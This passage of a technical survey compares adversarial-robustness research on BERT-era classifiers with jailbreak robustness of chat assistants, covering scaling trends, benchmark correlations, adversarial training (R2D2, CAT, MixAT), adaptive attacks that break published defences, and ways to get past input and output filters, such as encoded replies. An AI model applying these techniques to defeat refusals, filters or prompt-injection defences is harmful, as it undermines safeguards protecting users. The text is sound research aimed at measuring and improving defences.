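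Howe and colleagues measure both amounts as a share of the model's pretraining compute. Pretraining a Pythia model with N parameters takes about 1.8 × 10¹² × N operations, and processing one token takes about 2N. A millionth of the pretraining compute is therefore enough to process 900,000 tokens, whatever the model's size. Without this adjustment, larger models would look harder to attack merely because each step of the search takes more compute.

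The lines for larger models were still higher after the adjustment. When the defender used the same share of pretraining compute, an attacker needed a larger share to reach a 2% success rate against a larger model. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

This is a long extrapolation. The lines on the main plot stop at 6.7 billion parameters and are for spam filters, not assistants. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The forecast also assumes that attackers keep using GCG, although better search algorithms now exist, and that they run the search on the large model itself. They could instead build suffixes on a small model and try them on a large one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi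 and colleagues (2026) built suffixes on a Qwen2.5 assistant with 0.5 billion parameters, and these succeeded on 15% of requests to a newer Qwen3 assistant with 8 billion. More compute did not raise this rate much.

Some of the assumptions may also be too pessimistic for defenders. GCG is a slow way to generate training examples, and Howe and colleagues point out that methods that directly alter a model's internal states can find them with less compute. Real developers can also add filters and other defences that the study left out. The evidence that attackers have the advantage at a given model size is reasonably good for this attack and this defence, but the suggestion that defenders will win at much larger sizes is a hypothesis.

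### Why HarmBench found no such trend

HarmBench found no relation between size and robustness within model families. The two studies count successes differently, since HarmBench includes requests that the model would have answered without an attack. One can estimate what HarmBench would have reported under the FAR.AI rule. If d is the share of plain requests that succeed and g is GCG's success rate, and if every request that succeeds alone also succeeds with a suffix, then the success rate on requests refused beforehand is

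(g − d) / (1 − d).

The table applies this to the 200 standard requests, using the rates that Mazeika and colleagues report.

| Family | Plain request, 7 billion | Plain request, 13 or 14 billion | Estimated GCG rate on refused requests, 7 billion | Estimated GCG rate on refused requests, 13 or 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.0% | 0.5% | 35% | 28% |
| Orca 2 | 41.0% | 44.0% | 25% | 25% |
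| Baichuan 2 | 14.0% | 12.5% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen Chat | 7.0% | 9.5% | 78% | 82% |
| Koala | 49.5% | 29.5% | 65% | 76% |
| Vicuna | 21.5% | 13.5% | 87% | 85% |

The larger model is still not consistently more robust. Llama 2 Chat improves at 13 billion parameters but not at 70 billion. These estimates are rough because a suffix sometimes stops a model from answering a request it would otherwise have answered. Even so, HarmBench's counting rule does not seem to be masking a benefit of size. Under that rule, the FAR.AI trend would probably have been steeper, since the smallest assistant answered so many questions without an attack.

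The range of model sizes is a better explanation. The smallest assistant in the FAR.AI trend has 0.5 billion parameters and refused barely half of the harmful questions. Only the assistants with 3 billion or more refused over 90%. The smallest model in HarmBench has 7 billion. Size may matter a lot until models are large enough to refuse reliably, and much less after that.

Attack strength probably matters too. If a small assistant is jailbroken after 5 steps of GCG and a large one after 50, a 10-step attack makes the large one look safe, while a 500-step attack breaks both. Mazeika and colleagues say a single GCG test case takes about 20 minutes on a powerful GPU, so theirs was a long search. The FAR.AI paper lists only 2 or 10 steps for attacks on the untrained classifiers, and that list omits the refusal task.

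Ehghaghi and colleagues provide a useful check. They used HarmBench's standard requests to run short attacks on Qwen2.5 assistants. Each attack had up to ten steps, and a success at any step counted.

| Attack | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

With ten steps of GCG, larger assistants again looked more robust, even though Ehghaghi and colleagues counted all requests as HarmBench does. Size made little difference against the two attacks that used less compute. They also report that the compute GCG needed to reach a 50% success rate was 20 times as high for the largest assistant as for the smallest. Most of this increase arose because each step takes more compute on a larger model. The largest assistant has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the number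 of steps rose by only about a third.

However, another study of the same model family found no trend with size. Wang and colleagues reported GCG success rates of 55.7%, 57.1% and 54.3% for Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their rate for the smallest model is more than 40 points below the one Ehghaghi and colleagues obtained. The studies used different requests, judges and search settings, which evidently affected the results more than size did.

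Differences in safety training could also explain why the families differ, but they don't fit the FAR.AI explanation well. If larger models learn more from safety training, size should help most in the families that had the most of it. Yet neither Llama 2 Chat nor Baichuan 2, both heavily safety-trained, became consistently more robust with size. Saturation can't explain the Llama 2 Chat result, because GCG failed on about two-thirds of the requests at every size. Training on attacks written by people may teach models little about resisting the gibberish GCG produces. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training on natural-language attacks lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

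Later results make a general rule about size even less likely. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), GCG's success rate rose from 33.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 32 billion. *JailBound* (2026) used a different attack on Qwen2.5 and found the 14-billion-parameter model more vulnerable than the smaller and larger ones. In the FAR.AI experiment, the 14-billion-parameter assistant had been the most robust.

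## Old robustness benchmarks compared with jailbreak scores

An assistant's size is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Its score on an older robustness test might be a better guide, and this is the boldest of the three predictions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected older robustness scores and jailbreak scores for 26 open chat models to find out whether "safety" benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

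### An ability score from twelve benchmarks

To measure ability, Ren and colleagues used twelve standard tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the entries z_ij.
2. Find the weights w_1 to w_12, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of a model's results varies most from model to model. This weighted sum is the first principal component.
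3. Give model i the ability score Σ_j w_j z_ij.
4. Rank the models by ability and by a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a single number summarises their results fairly well. Scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If all twelve weights were equal, a score of 4.85 would be equivalent to being about 1.4 standard deviations above average on every test.

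Ren and colleagues scored each safety benchmark so that higher means safer. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attempts that fail.

### Old tests follow ability, jailbreak resistance doesn't

The table gives the rank correlations for six tests. AdvGLUE++ is a 2023 successor to AdvGLUE, with word swaps made to fool early open chat models. TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a language model to write and refine jailbreak prompts along several branches. The last column uses training compute instead of ability, for the 21 models whose training compute is known.

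| Test | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Scores on ANLI, a set of questions crowd workers wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, now track ability about as closely as MMLU scores do (83.2%). MMLU is one of the tests that make up the ability score.

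AdvGLUE consists of ordinary GLUE tasks that attacks have altered. The original tasks had a 61.7% correlation with ability, almost the same as AdvGLUE's 65.5%. On five of the six sets of questions, the altered version correlated more strongly with ability than the original did. Ren and colleagues conclude that the attacks do little to separate AdvGLUE from ability. That seems right, although two tests can be equally correlated with ability and still rank the models differently.

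Jailbreak resistance seems to have had little to do with ability. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, but only TAP's is statistically significant. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Ren and colleagues describe the split as one between static and dynamic tests, which fits their results for images but not for text. For images, accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to an attack that uses each model's gradients had a correlation of −41.8%, though this was measured on a different set of models, most of them adversarially trained. For text, the jailbreaks were static too, because they were reused HarmBench prompts that people had written or that HarmBench's makers had generated on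 other models.

A more likely reason for the split in text is that the tests measure different behavior. Models score well on ANLI and AdvGLUE by answering correctly, which more capable models are more likely to do, but they score well on a jailbreak test by declining to answer, which a capable model needs training to do.

### How far the two kinds of score could agree

None of this directly tests the third prediction, because Ren and colleagues correlated each test with ability and not the tests with one another. Their figures do limit the answer. Let r₁ be an old test's correlation with ability and r₂ a jailbreak test's. If both come from the same models, the correlation between the two tests must lie between

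r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The reason is geometric, since one can treat each test as an arrow and a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. AdvGLUE's correlation of 0.655 with ability corresponds to an angle of 49.1°, and GCG's correlation of −0.284 corresponds to 106.5°. The angle between AdvGLUE and GCG is smallest if they lie on the same side of ability (106.5 − 49.1 = 57.4°) and largest if they lie on opposite sides (106.5 + 49.1 = 155.6°). Their correlation must therefore lie between −0.91 and +0.54, the cosines of those two angles. The same limits apply to rank correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks.

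| | Human-written jailbreaks | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | −0.81 to +0.29 | −0.87 to +0.17 | −0.79 to +0.32 |
| AdvGLUE | −0.92 to +0.51 | −0.96 to +0.40 | −0.91 to +0.54 |
| AdvGLUE++ | −0.99 to +0.70 | −1.00 to +0.61 | −0.98 to +0.72 |

ANLI results did not predict TAP results. Even in the most favourable case, a model's rank on ANLI would be almost useless for guessing its rank under TAP. It is unclear whether AdvGLUE results predicted GCG results, because the correlation could be +0.54, which would be moderately useful, or −0.91, which would mean that AdvGLUE ranked the models in nearly the reverse order.

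The midpoint of each range, r₁r₂, is the correlation two tests would have if they were related only through ability. It is −0.19 for AdvGLUE and GCG, and −0.35 for ANLI and TAP. The old scores would therefore be useful only if whatever they measure besides ability helped against jailbreaks enough to outweigh this negative correlation.

These limits apply to the 26 models in the study and could change with a different selection. Eight of the 26 are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Ren and colleagues had all the scores and could have computed the missing correlations directly, which would have been far more informative than my limits.

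Their results for 27 base models, meaning pretrained models without chat training, are clearer. Ability had a correlation of 74.5% with ANLI scores, −79.2% with resistance to human-written jailbreaks and −78.7% with resistance to TAP. The formula then puts the correlation between ANLI scores and TAP resistance at −17% or lower, so the base models that did better on ANLI tended to comply with more jailbreaks. This is unsurprising, because a base model has no training to refuse and mostly fails to comply when it can't follow the request. Chat training weakened the correlation between ability and TAP resistance from −78.7% to −42.8%. That supports the original reason for doubting the prediction, which was that developers can give similar pretrained models very different refusal training.

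Adaptive attacks might give a different result. When Panfilov and colleagues ran new attacks against each target, more capable models were generally harder to jailbreak. If r₂ is positive, so is r₁r₂, and AdvGLUE scores should rise with jailbreak resistance. But this would happen only because both rise with ability, so MMLU would predict jailbreak resistance at least as well. An old robustness score is useful only if it improves on the prediction from an ordinary ability test.

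### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the old tests

Researchers began giving the old tests to chat assistants within months of ChatGPT's release. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT and nine other models label the 576 examples in AdvGLUE's public development set, along with 1,200 questions from ANLI's third round. The models received instructions but no further training. ChatGPT made the fewest mistakes on every task. Averaged over the five AdvGLUE tasks, it got 30% wrong, compared with 56% for DeBERTa-large and 53% for random guessing. On ANLI it got 55% wrong, where guessing would get 67% wrong. (The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they are plain error rates, since they include examples that a model might have got wrong without any attack.)

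The comparison exaggerates ChatGPT's lead, because DeBERTa-large had scored 61 out of 100 on AdvGLUE's full test after fine-tuning on the ordinary tasks. It also doesn't show that size explains the lead, because GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical error rates on all six tasks. Both models may have given the same answer to every question, or someone may have copied a row by mistake.

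Wang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and most of their other models did not refuse requests in the first place. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from a group that overlaps with AdvGLUE's makers, compared two assistants on both older robustness benchmarks and jailbreaks. On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 scored 78.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 67.4%, each with the best of three prompts. The best fine-tuned pre-chat model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard scored 65.8%, barely below GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also lost less accuracy than GPT-3.5 between the ordinary and altered examples, and was fooled by AdvGLUE's ANLI questions 37% of the time, against 61% for GPT-3.5.

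The order reversed under jailbreaks, with GPT-4 doing worse than GPT-3.5. *DecodingTrust* tested both models with hostile system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's first message. These prompts could make both models write toxic text almost every time, and GPT-4 was more toxic. In another test, the researchers measured how often each model agreed with stereotypes about groups of people. One system prompt only told the model to ignore its content policy. A second also told it to be biased against the group, which raised the agreement rate by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4. The paper suggests that this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

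For this pair, the model with the better AdvGLUE score was easier to jailbreak. One pair is weak evidence, because a random guess would be wrong half the time. Which model is easier to jailbreak also depends on the method. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular role-play prompt worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, but encoded requests worked more often on GPT-4, so an AdvGLUE score can't predict both results.

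### Fifteen models from 2025

Data from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that runs more than 40 safety tests, allow a larger comparison. One of the paper's tables describes AdvGLUE's examples as "jailbreak prompts", although they are texts such as film reviews and pairs of questions. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ make up the platform's whole score for "adversarial robustness", which is meant to cover jailbreaking attempts. The platform is therefore built on the assumption that the third prediction is true.

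Its results don't support the assumption. The platform also gives models a fixed set of harmful prompts from the WildGuard benchmark and measures the share of safe replies. For the 15 models with both scores, I get a rank correlation of −0.05 between adversarial robustness and safe replies. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.55 to +0.47, so a moderate relation in either direction is possible. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest share of safe replies, 93.9%, and one of the lower robustness scores, 36.2. Grok 3 had a robustness score of 65.0, but only 82.5% of its replies were safe.

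Some of the robustness scores are probably wrong. A version of Qwen2.5 14B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got 0% of AdvGLUE's film reviews right, when guessing would give 50%. Answers must be exactly "positive" or "negative", and anything else is presumably marked wrong. The 7B version got only 14% right on film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespeare's, with no attempt to fool a model. So the low scores probably come from the format of the answers rather than the attacks. Among the seven models with robustness scores above 57, where this is less of a worry, the correlation is −0.18, but seven models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

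*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It gives seven assistants overall scores for safety and robustness, and the two mostly rise together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do well on both, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku do worse on both. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, ranking last in robustness but second in safety. The rank correlation is about +0.3 with Llama and +0.8 without it. The scores are broad totals, and the weaker assistants are mostly older or smaller, so general progress at the companies could explain the pattern without any link between robustness and safety.

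### Solved by scale, or stale?

AdvGLUE scores don't show that scale has solved the old tests, though the high correlation between ANLI and ability might suggest it has. Deniz and colleagues used the same 576 development examples as the ChatGPT study of February 2023, so their results can be compared. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
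| Random guessing | 47% | 47% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 70% | – |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77% | 58% |

Accuracy on these examples rose by at most 7 points in two years, while models improved rapidly at almost everything else. The studies used different prompts and handled badly formatted answers differently, which may hide some improvement. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. Still, leading assistants in early 2025 got about a quarter of AdvGLUE wrong, more than three years after its release.

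AdvGLUE++ was harder still. Wang and colleagues built it by running five of AdvGLUE's word-level attacks, including TextFooler, against three open chat models from 2023: Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting examples. The table shows how often TextFooler's examples succeeded, grouped by the models the attack originally targeted.

| Original target of TextFooler | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
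|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 30% | 25% |
| Alpaca 7B | 44% | 41% |
| Vicuna 13B | 65% | 57% |

The attack was four years old and had not been improved. Targeting newer models with it roughly doubled its success against GPT-4, even though the search did not use GPT-4. Much of GPT-4's apparent robustness on AdvGLUE therefore came from the age of the examples.

Invalid examples may account for part of the increase. On pairs of Quora questions altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of the altered questions no longer match their labels. Wrong labels may also have affected the 2025 results, since GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, all from different companies, scored between 43% and 50% on two of the two-choice tasks in AdvGLUE++. If many of the labels are wrong, even much better models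 would not score much higher.

Searching for new attacks on each model is the better test, and word swaps found this way still work. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence in each label, which an assistant often doesn't reveal. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead asks the model how confident it is and uses the reply to choose the next swap. Against classifiers based on Llama 3 and Mistral, this flipped labels more often than earlier black-box methods did. One of those methods asked the model to rewrite the text with synonyms until its own label for the text changed, with up to twenty attempts.

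So the old tests became outdated more than they were solved by scaling up models. ANLI comes closest to an exception, because GPT-4 made real progress on questions that GPT-3 had failed. But these results don't show how well GPT-4 would do on questions that workers wrote to fool it.

Researchers still use the fixed sets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ a standard for testing language understanding under common text attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how much less accurate compressed models are on AdvGLUE++ than on GLUE. This is reasonable because a fixed set can show whether compression has made a model worse at reading altered text. Fixed sets are much less suitable for ranking assistants from different developers, because those assistants may have different weaknesses.

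Static jailbreak sets become outdated in the same way. In HarmBench's tests on Llama 2 70B Chat, GCG suffixes built on other models succeeded less than half as often as suffixes built on the model itself. A fixed set of old jailbreaks can therefore understate how easily a determined attacker would succeed, though it does measure refusal. A fixed set of altered film reviews can also understate an attacker's success, and it doesn't measure refusal. Running a new word-swap attack on every assistant would correct the understatement but still wouldn't measure refusal.

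## Adversarial training and safety filters: which defence lessons carried over

Work on classifiers also produced defences, many of which failed. The main method, adversarial training, needed a new goal before it could protect refusals. The warning about weak testing applied to chat assistants almost unchanged, though many researchers ignored it at first.

### Small changes to word embeddings

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. Let x be an input with correct label y, θ the model's weights and l the loss. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training lets an attacker first change each input by a small amount δ:

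min over θ of E[ max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the model to reduce that worst-case loss (the outer minimum). In an image, δ is a slight change to the pixels. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and running an attack like TextFooler on every training sentence would be slow. Researchers working on BERT therefore added δ to the words' embeddings. The altered vectors usually match no real word, but gradient descent can find them quickly.

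FreeLB, one of these methods, uses the formula above and saves time by computing gradients once for both the attack and the weight update. SMART, another, compares the prediction for the altered input with the model's own prediction for the original, not with the correct label. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, took over this idea for their method, ALUM, which minimises

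E[ l(f(x; θ), y) + α max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ].

The second term penalises the model when its answer changes after the embeddings move slightly, and α sets the weight of this penalty. If a classifier wrongly calls a positive review negative, FreeLB trains it to call the altered review positive. ALUM's second term only penalises giving the two versions different answers, and the first term corrects the mistake. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better, especially where labels are unreliable, as in BERT's pretraining, where another word would often fit the gap as well as the hidden one.

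Liu and colleagues used the adversarial training method ALUM for the second half of BERT-base's pretraining, which made each step take about 1.5 times as long. The model's score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, rose from 88.5 to 90.8. Spending a similar amount of extra time on ordinary pretraining raised it only to 89.6. This was surprising because adversarial training had often made image classifiers worse on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues also report large gains on ANLI and other difficult test sets, but these sets are static, so the gains don't show how ALUM would fare against a new attack.

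AdvGLUE is also static. Wang and colleagues tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT (another robust-training method from the period) on it, and the improvements were small.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 |
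| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |

Even SMART's 3.5-point gain for RoBERTa came entirely from one task. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, accuracy rose from 45% to 70%, which alone adds 5 points to an average over five tasks. On the other four tasks, the model with SMART scored almost 2 points lower on average. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, far fewer than any of the others, so SMART may simply have made fine-tuning on a small dataset more stable.

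FreeLB raised accuracy on one group of template-based questions from 38% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on TextFooler's synonym swaps from 57% to 52%. This is also odd, because FreeLB should have been most likely to help against synonym swaps, the attack most like the small embedding changes it trains on.

By 2022, adversarial training had somewhat improved language models' performance on ordinary tasks but had improved their performance on AdvGLUE little. Someone extrapolating from these results would not have expected it to make chat assistants much more robust.

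### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues argue that adversarial training is meant to make a classifier's answers change less when an input is slightly altered, but in an assistant its purpose is to rule out certain outputs whatever the input. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains on real GCG suffixes rather than altered embeddings.

GCG is too slow to start afresh for every training example, so R2D2 keeps a pool of half-finished attacks:

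1. Set up 180 attacks, each with a harmful prompt x and an agreeing opening t that GCG tries to elicit.
2. Draw eight of them and run five more GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. Update the model to lower the sum of three losses. The "away" loss, −log(1 − p(t | x)), is high when the model is likely to agree. The "toward" loss, −log p(refusal | x), is high when it is unlikely to give a fixed refusal. The last is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.
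4. Repeat 500 times, restarting a fifth of the attacks every 50 rounds.

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. The whole procedure used 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as 40 full attacks of 500 steps each, and took 16 hours on eight powerful GPUs.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the pretrained model Mistral 7B. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, an assistant that other developers built from the same model. The table gives success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

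| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Zephyr complied with most plain requests, so attacks had few refusals to overcome, and part of R2D2's advantage is that it learned to refuse. Its result against GCG is still impressive, since GCG succeeded on 28% of the same requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust open model. R2D2 was weaker on requests with a passage of context, where GCG succeeded 21% of the time.

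R2D2 hardly helped against TAP, in which a language model keeps rewording the request. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to TAP being so unlike GCG, and suggest training on several kinds of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a more specific weakness. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. TAP rewords a request many times, so it would probably find a form that R2D2 did not refuse. Classifiers had similarly learned to associate a single word with the label "contradiction".

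Capability benchmarks such as MMLU did not reveal the problem because they normally leave out the markers that surround a user's message in a chat. Without those markers, R2D2 behaved like an ordinary language model and answered the questions.

### The embedding method returns

Xhonneux and colleagues then returned to the older technique, citing FreeLB and SMART as evidence that altered embeddings could work in adversarial training. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), keeps R2D2's losses but finds its attacks by altering the embeddings of a harmful request. Each attack takes ten gradient steps in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely. The earlier embedding attack on Llama 2 gave developers a way to generate training examples with little compute, although it had seemed of little use to real attackers, who can only type words.

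R2D2 reportedly uses about 128 times as much computing as CAT for one attack, and at least 299 times as much for the whole training. CAPO, a variant of CAT, uses CAT's attack in a form of preference training and needs no separate set of harmless conversations.

Protection against altered embeddings carried over to text attacks. On 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. Phi-3 Mini trained with CAPO resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack in the main tests. The altered embeddings were essential, because the same fine-tuning without them did not make Gemma, a small Google model, more robust. But PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini.

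*MixAT* (2025) used a harder test, in which a request counts as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. This is closer to measuring worst-case robustness, since a real attacker can try one method after another. The paper also introduces the MixAT defence, which rewords each harmful request persuasively and then alters the embeddings of the reworded version. The table shows versions of Zephyr 7B. The last column gives the share of safe but dangerous-looking requests that the model answers, so higher is better.

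| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT looked strong against GCG alone but failed on 70% of requests once the attacker could choose among methods. LAT, a related method that alters the model's hidden states, failed on 52.5% to 97.5%, depending on the version. Training only on reworded requests left 77.5% open to at least one attack. The two techniques worked much better together than separately, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion about variety.

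But MixAT also cut the share of safe but dangerous-looking requests that Llama 3 8B answered, from 98% to 40%. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the model answers safe requests.

These percentages also vary widely between studies. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 57.5% in HarmBench, 40% in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues and 7.5% in *MixAT*. The studies used different samples of requests and set-ups, and PAIR's results depend on which language model writes the prompts. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

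Theory has begun to explain why training on embedding changes that match no real words should protect against attacks written in words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a much simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt. The attacker perturbs the embeddings of these examples in training and the last few examples themselves at test time. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another theoretical result, with some experimental support, that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If that holds for large assistants, developers could train them on short attacks, which take less compute, and still protect them against long ones. This would not help against an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding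 a suffix.

So the technique from the BERT years worked better on assistants than its AdvGLUE scores suggested, probably in part because the new task is easier to state. CAT mostly has to make the model give the same refusal to a known type of request, while FreeLB had to keep the model's output correct for every film review and every question about a passage.

### Defences that lasted until someone attacked them

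All the results so far come from researchers testing their own or rival defences with existing attacks. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes how this approach led to around 9,000 papers in ten years but very limited progress when researchers used it with images.

Carlini illustrates the point with a defence from a leading security conference. The defended image classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered images. When he ran the original attack, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%. This showed that the attack was going in the wrong direction, so he changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

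Checking an image defence was straightforward in principle, because anyone who can train a model by gradient descent can attack it the same way, adjusting the input instead of the weights. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model defence.

In a February 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues warned that work on assistants risked repeating the cycle of weak defences and later refutations. They also feared that some weak defences might be accepted indefinitely because nobody refuted them. Outsiders had broken many of the earlier defences, but attacks on assistants take so much computing and human effort that many researchers would lack the means or the incentive to try.

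They proposed simpler tests with a known solution. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. An attack that fails to extract the key is then known to be too weak, as in Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test on GPT-2.

Eight months later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks achieved more than 90% against most of the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it was not unreasonable to worry about who had the resources for such work.

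"The Attacker Moves Second" did not need a fundamentally new attack to break defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It used a general loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the promising ones to guide the next attempt. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario where a fixed set of old attacks had failed completely.

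One defence against prompt injection marks the text that the assistant should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. The 12 defences also included three methods that train the model on attacks, among them Circuit Breakers, a well-known defence against jailbreaks.

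Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing had become worse than a decade earlier, when researchers at least tried to adapt their attacks to the defence. Papers on assistants often reused a fixed list of old jailbreaks or ran GCG with its standard settings. AdvGLUE's attacks weren't adapted to the defence either, so the scores of SMART and FreeLB may be too high.

Experts are still better than automatic methods at attacking assistants, whereas a short program could find adversarial examples for image classifiers far more reliably than any person. A developer therefore can't establish whether an assistant's defences work by running a standard program, and has to recruit skilled people and give them a reason to try to break them.

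Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. A success rate above 90% therefore does not mean that an ordinary user could break the same defence quickly.

### A filter is a classifier again

Many developers add a separate filter that checks the user's prompt, the assistant's reply or both, and blocks text it classifies as harmful. The filter gives each text one of two labels, so an attack on it tries to flip the label, which is the problem researchers had studied on BERT.

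An attacker now has to solve both problems with a single prompt. Write F_in for the filter on prompts and F_out for the filter on replies, each returning 1 for "block". The attacker needs an x such that

F_in(x) = 0, F_out(Gen(x)) = 0 and J(Gen(x); P) = 1,

where J again judges whether the reply fulfils the forbidden request P. The last two conditions pull against each other. The reply has to contain the forbidden content and also look harmless to a filter trained to recognise it. This brings back the old requirement to preserve meaning, which jailbreakers had escaped, and applies it to the output. That requirement had made word-swap attacks much less successful.

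The attacker also has much less information than TextFooler used, because a blocked user usually learns only that the request failed, not how confident the filter was.

An obvious way to get around the output filter is to make the assistant encode its reply, so that the text looks harmless until the user decodes it. Mazeika and colleagues mention this weakness and recommend combining filters with defences inside the model. They left filters out of their large comparison because testing a filter fairly requires an attack designed for it.

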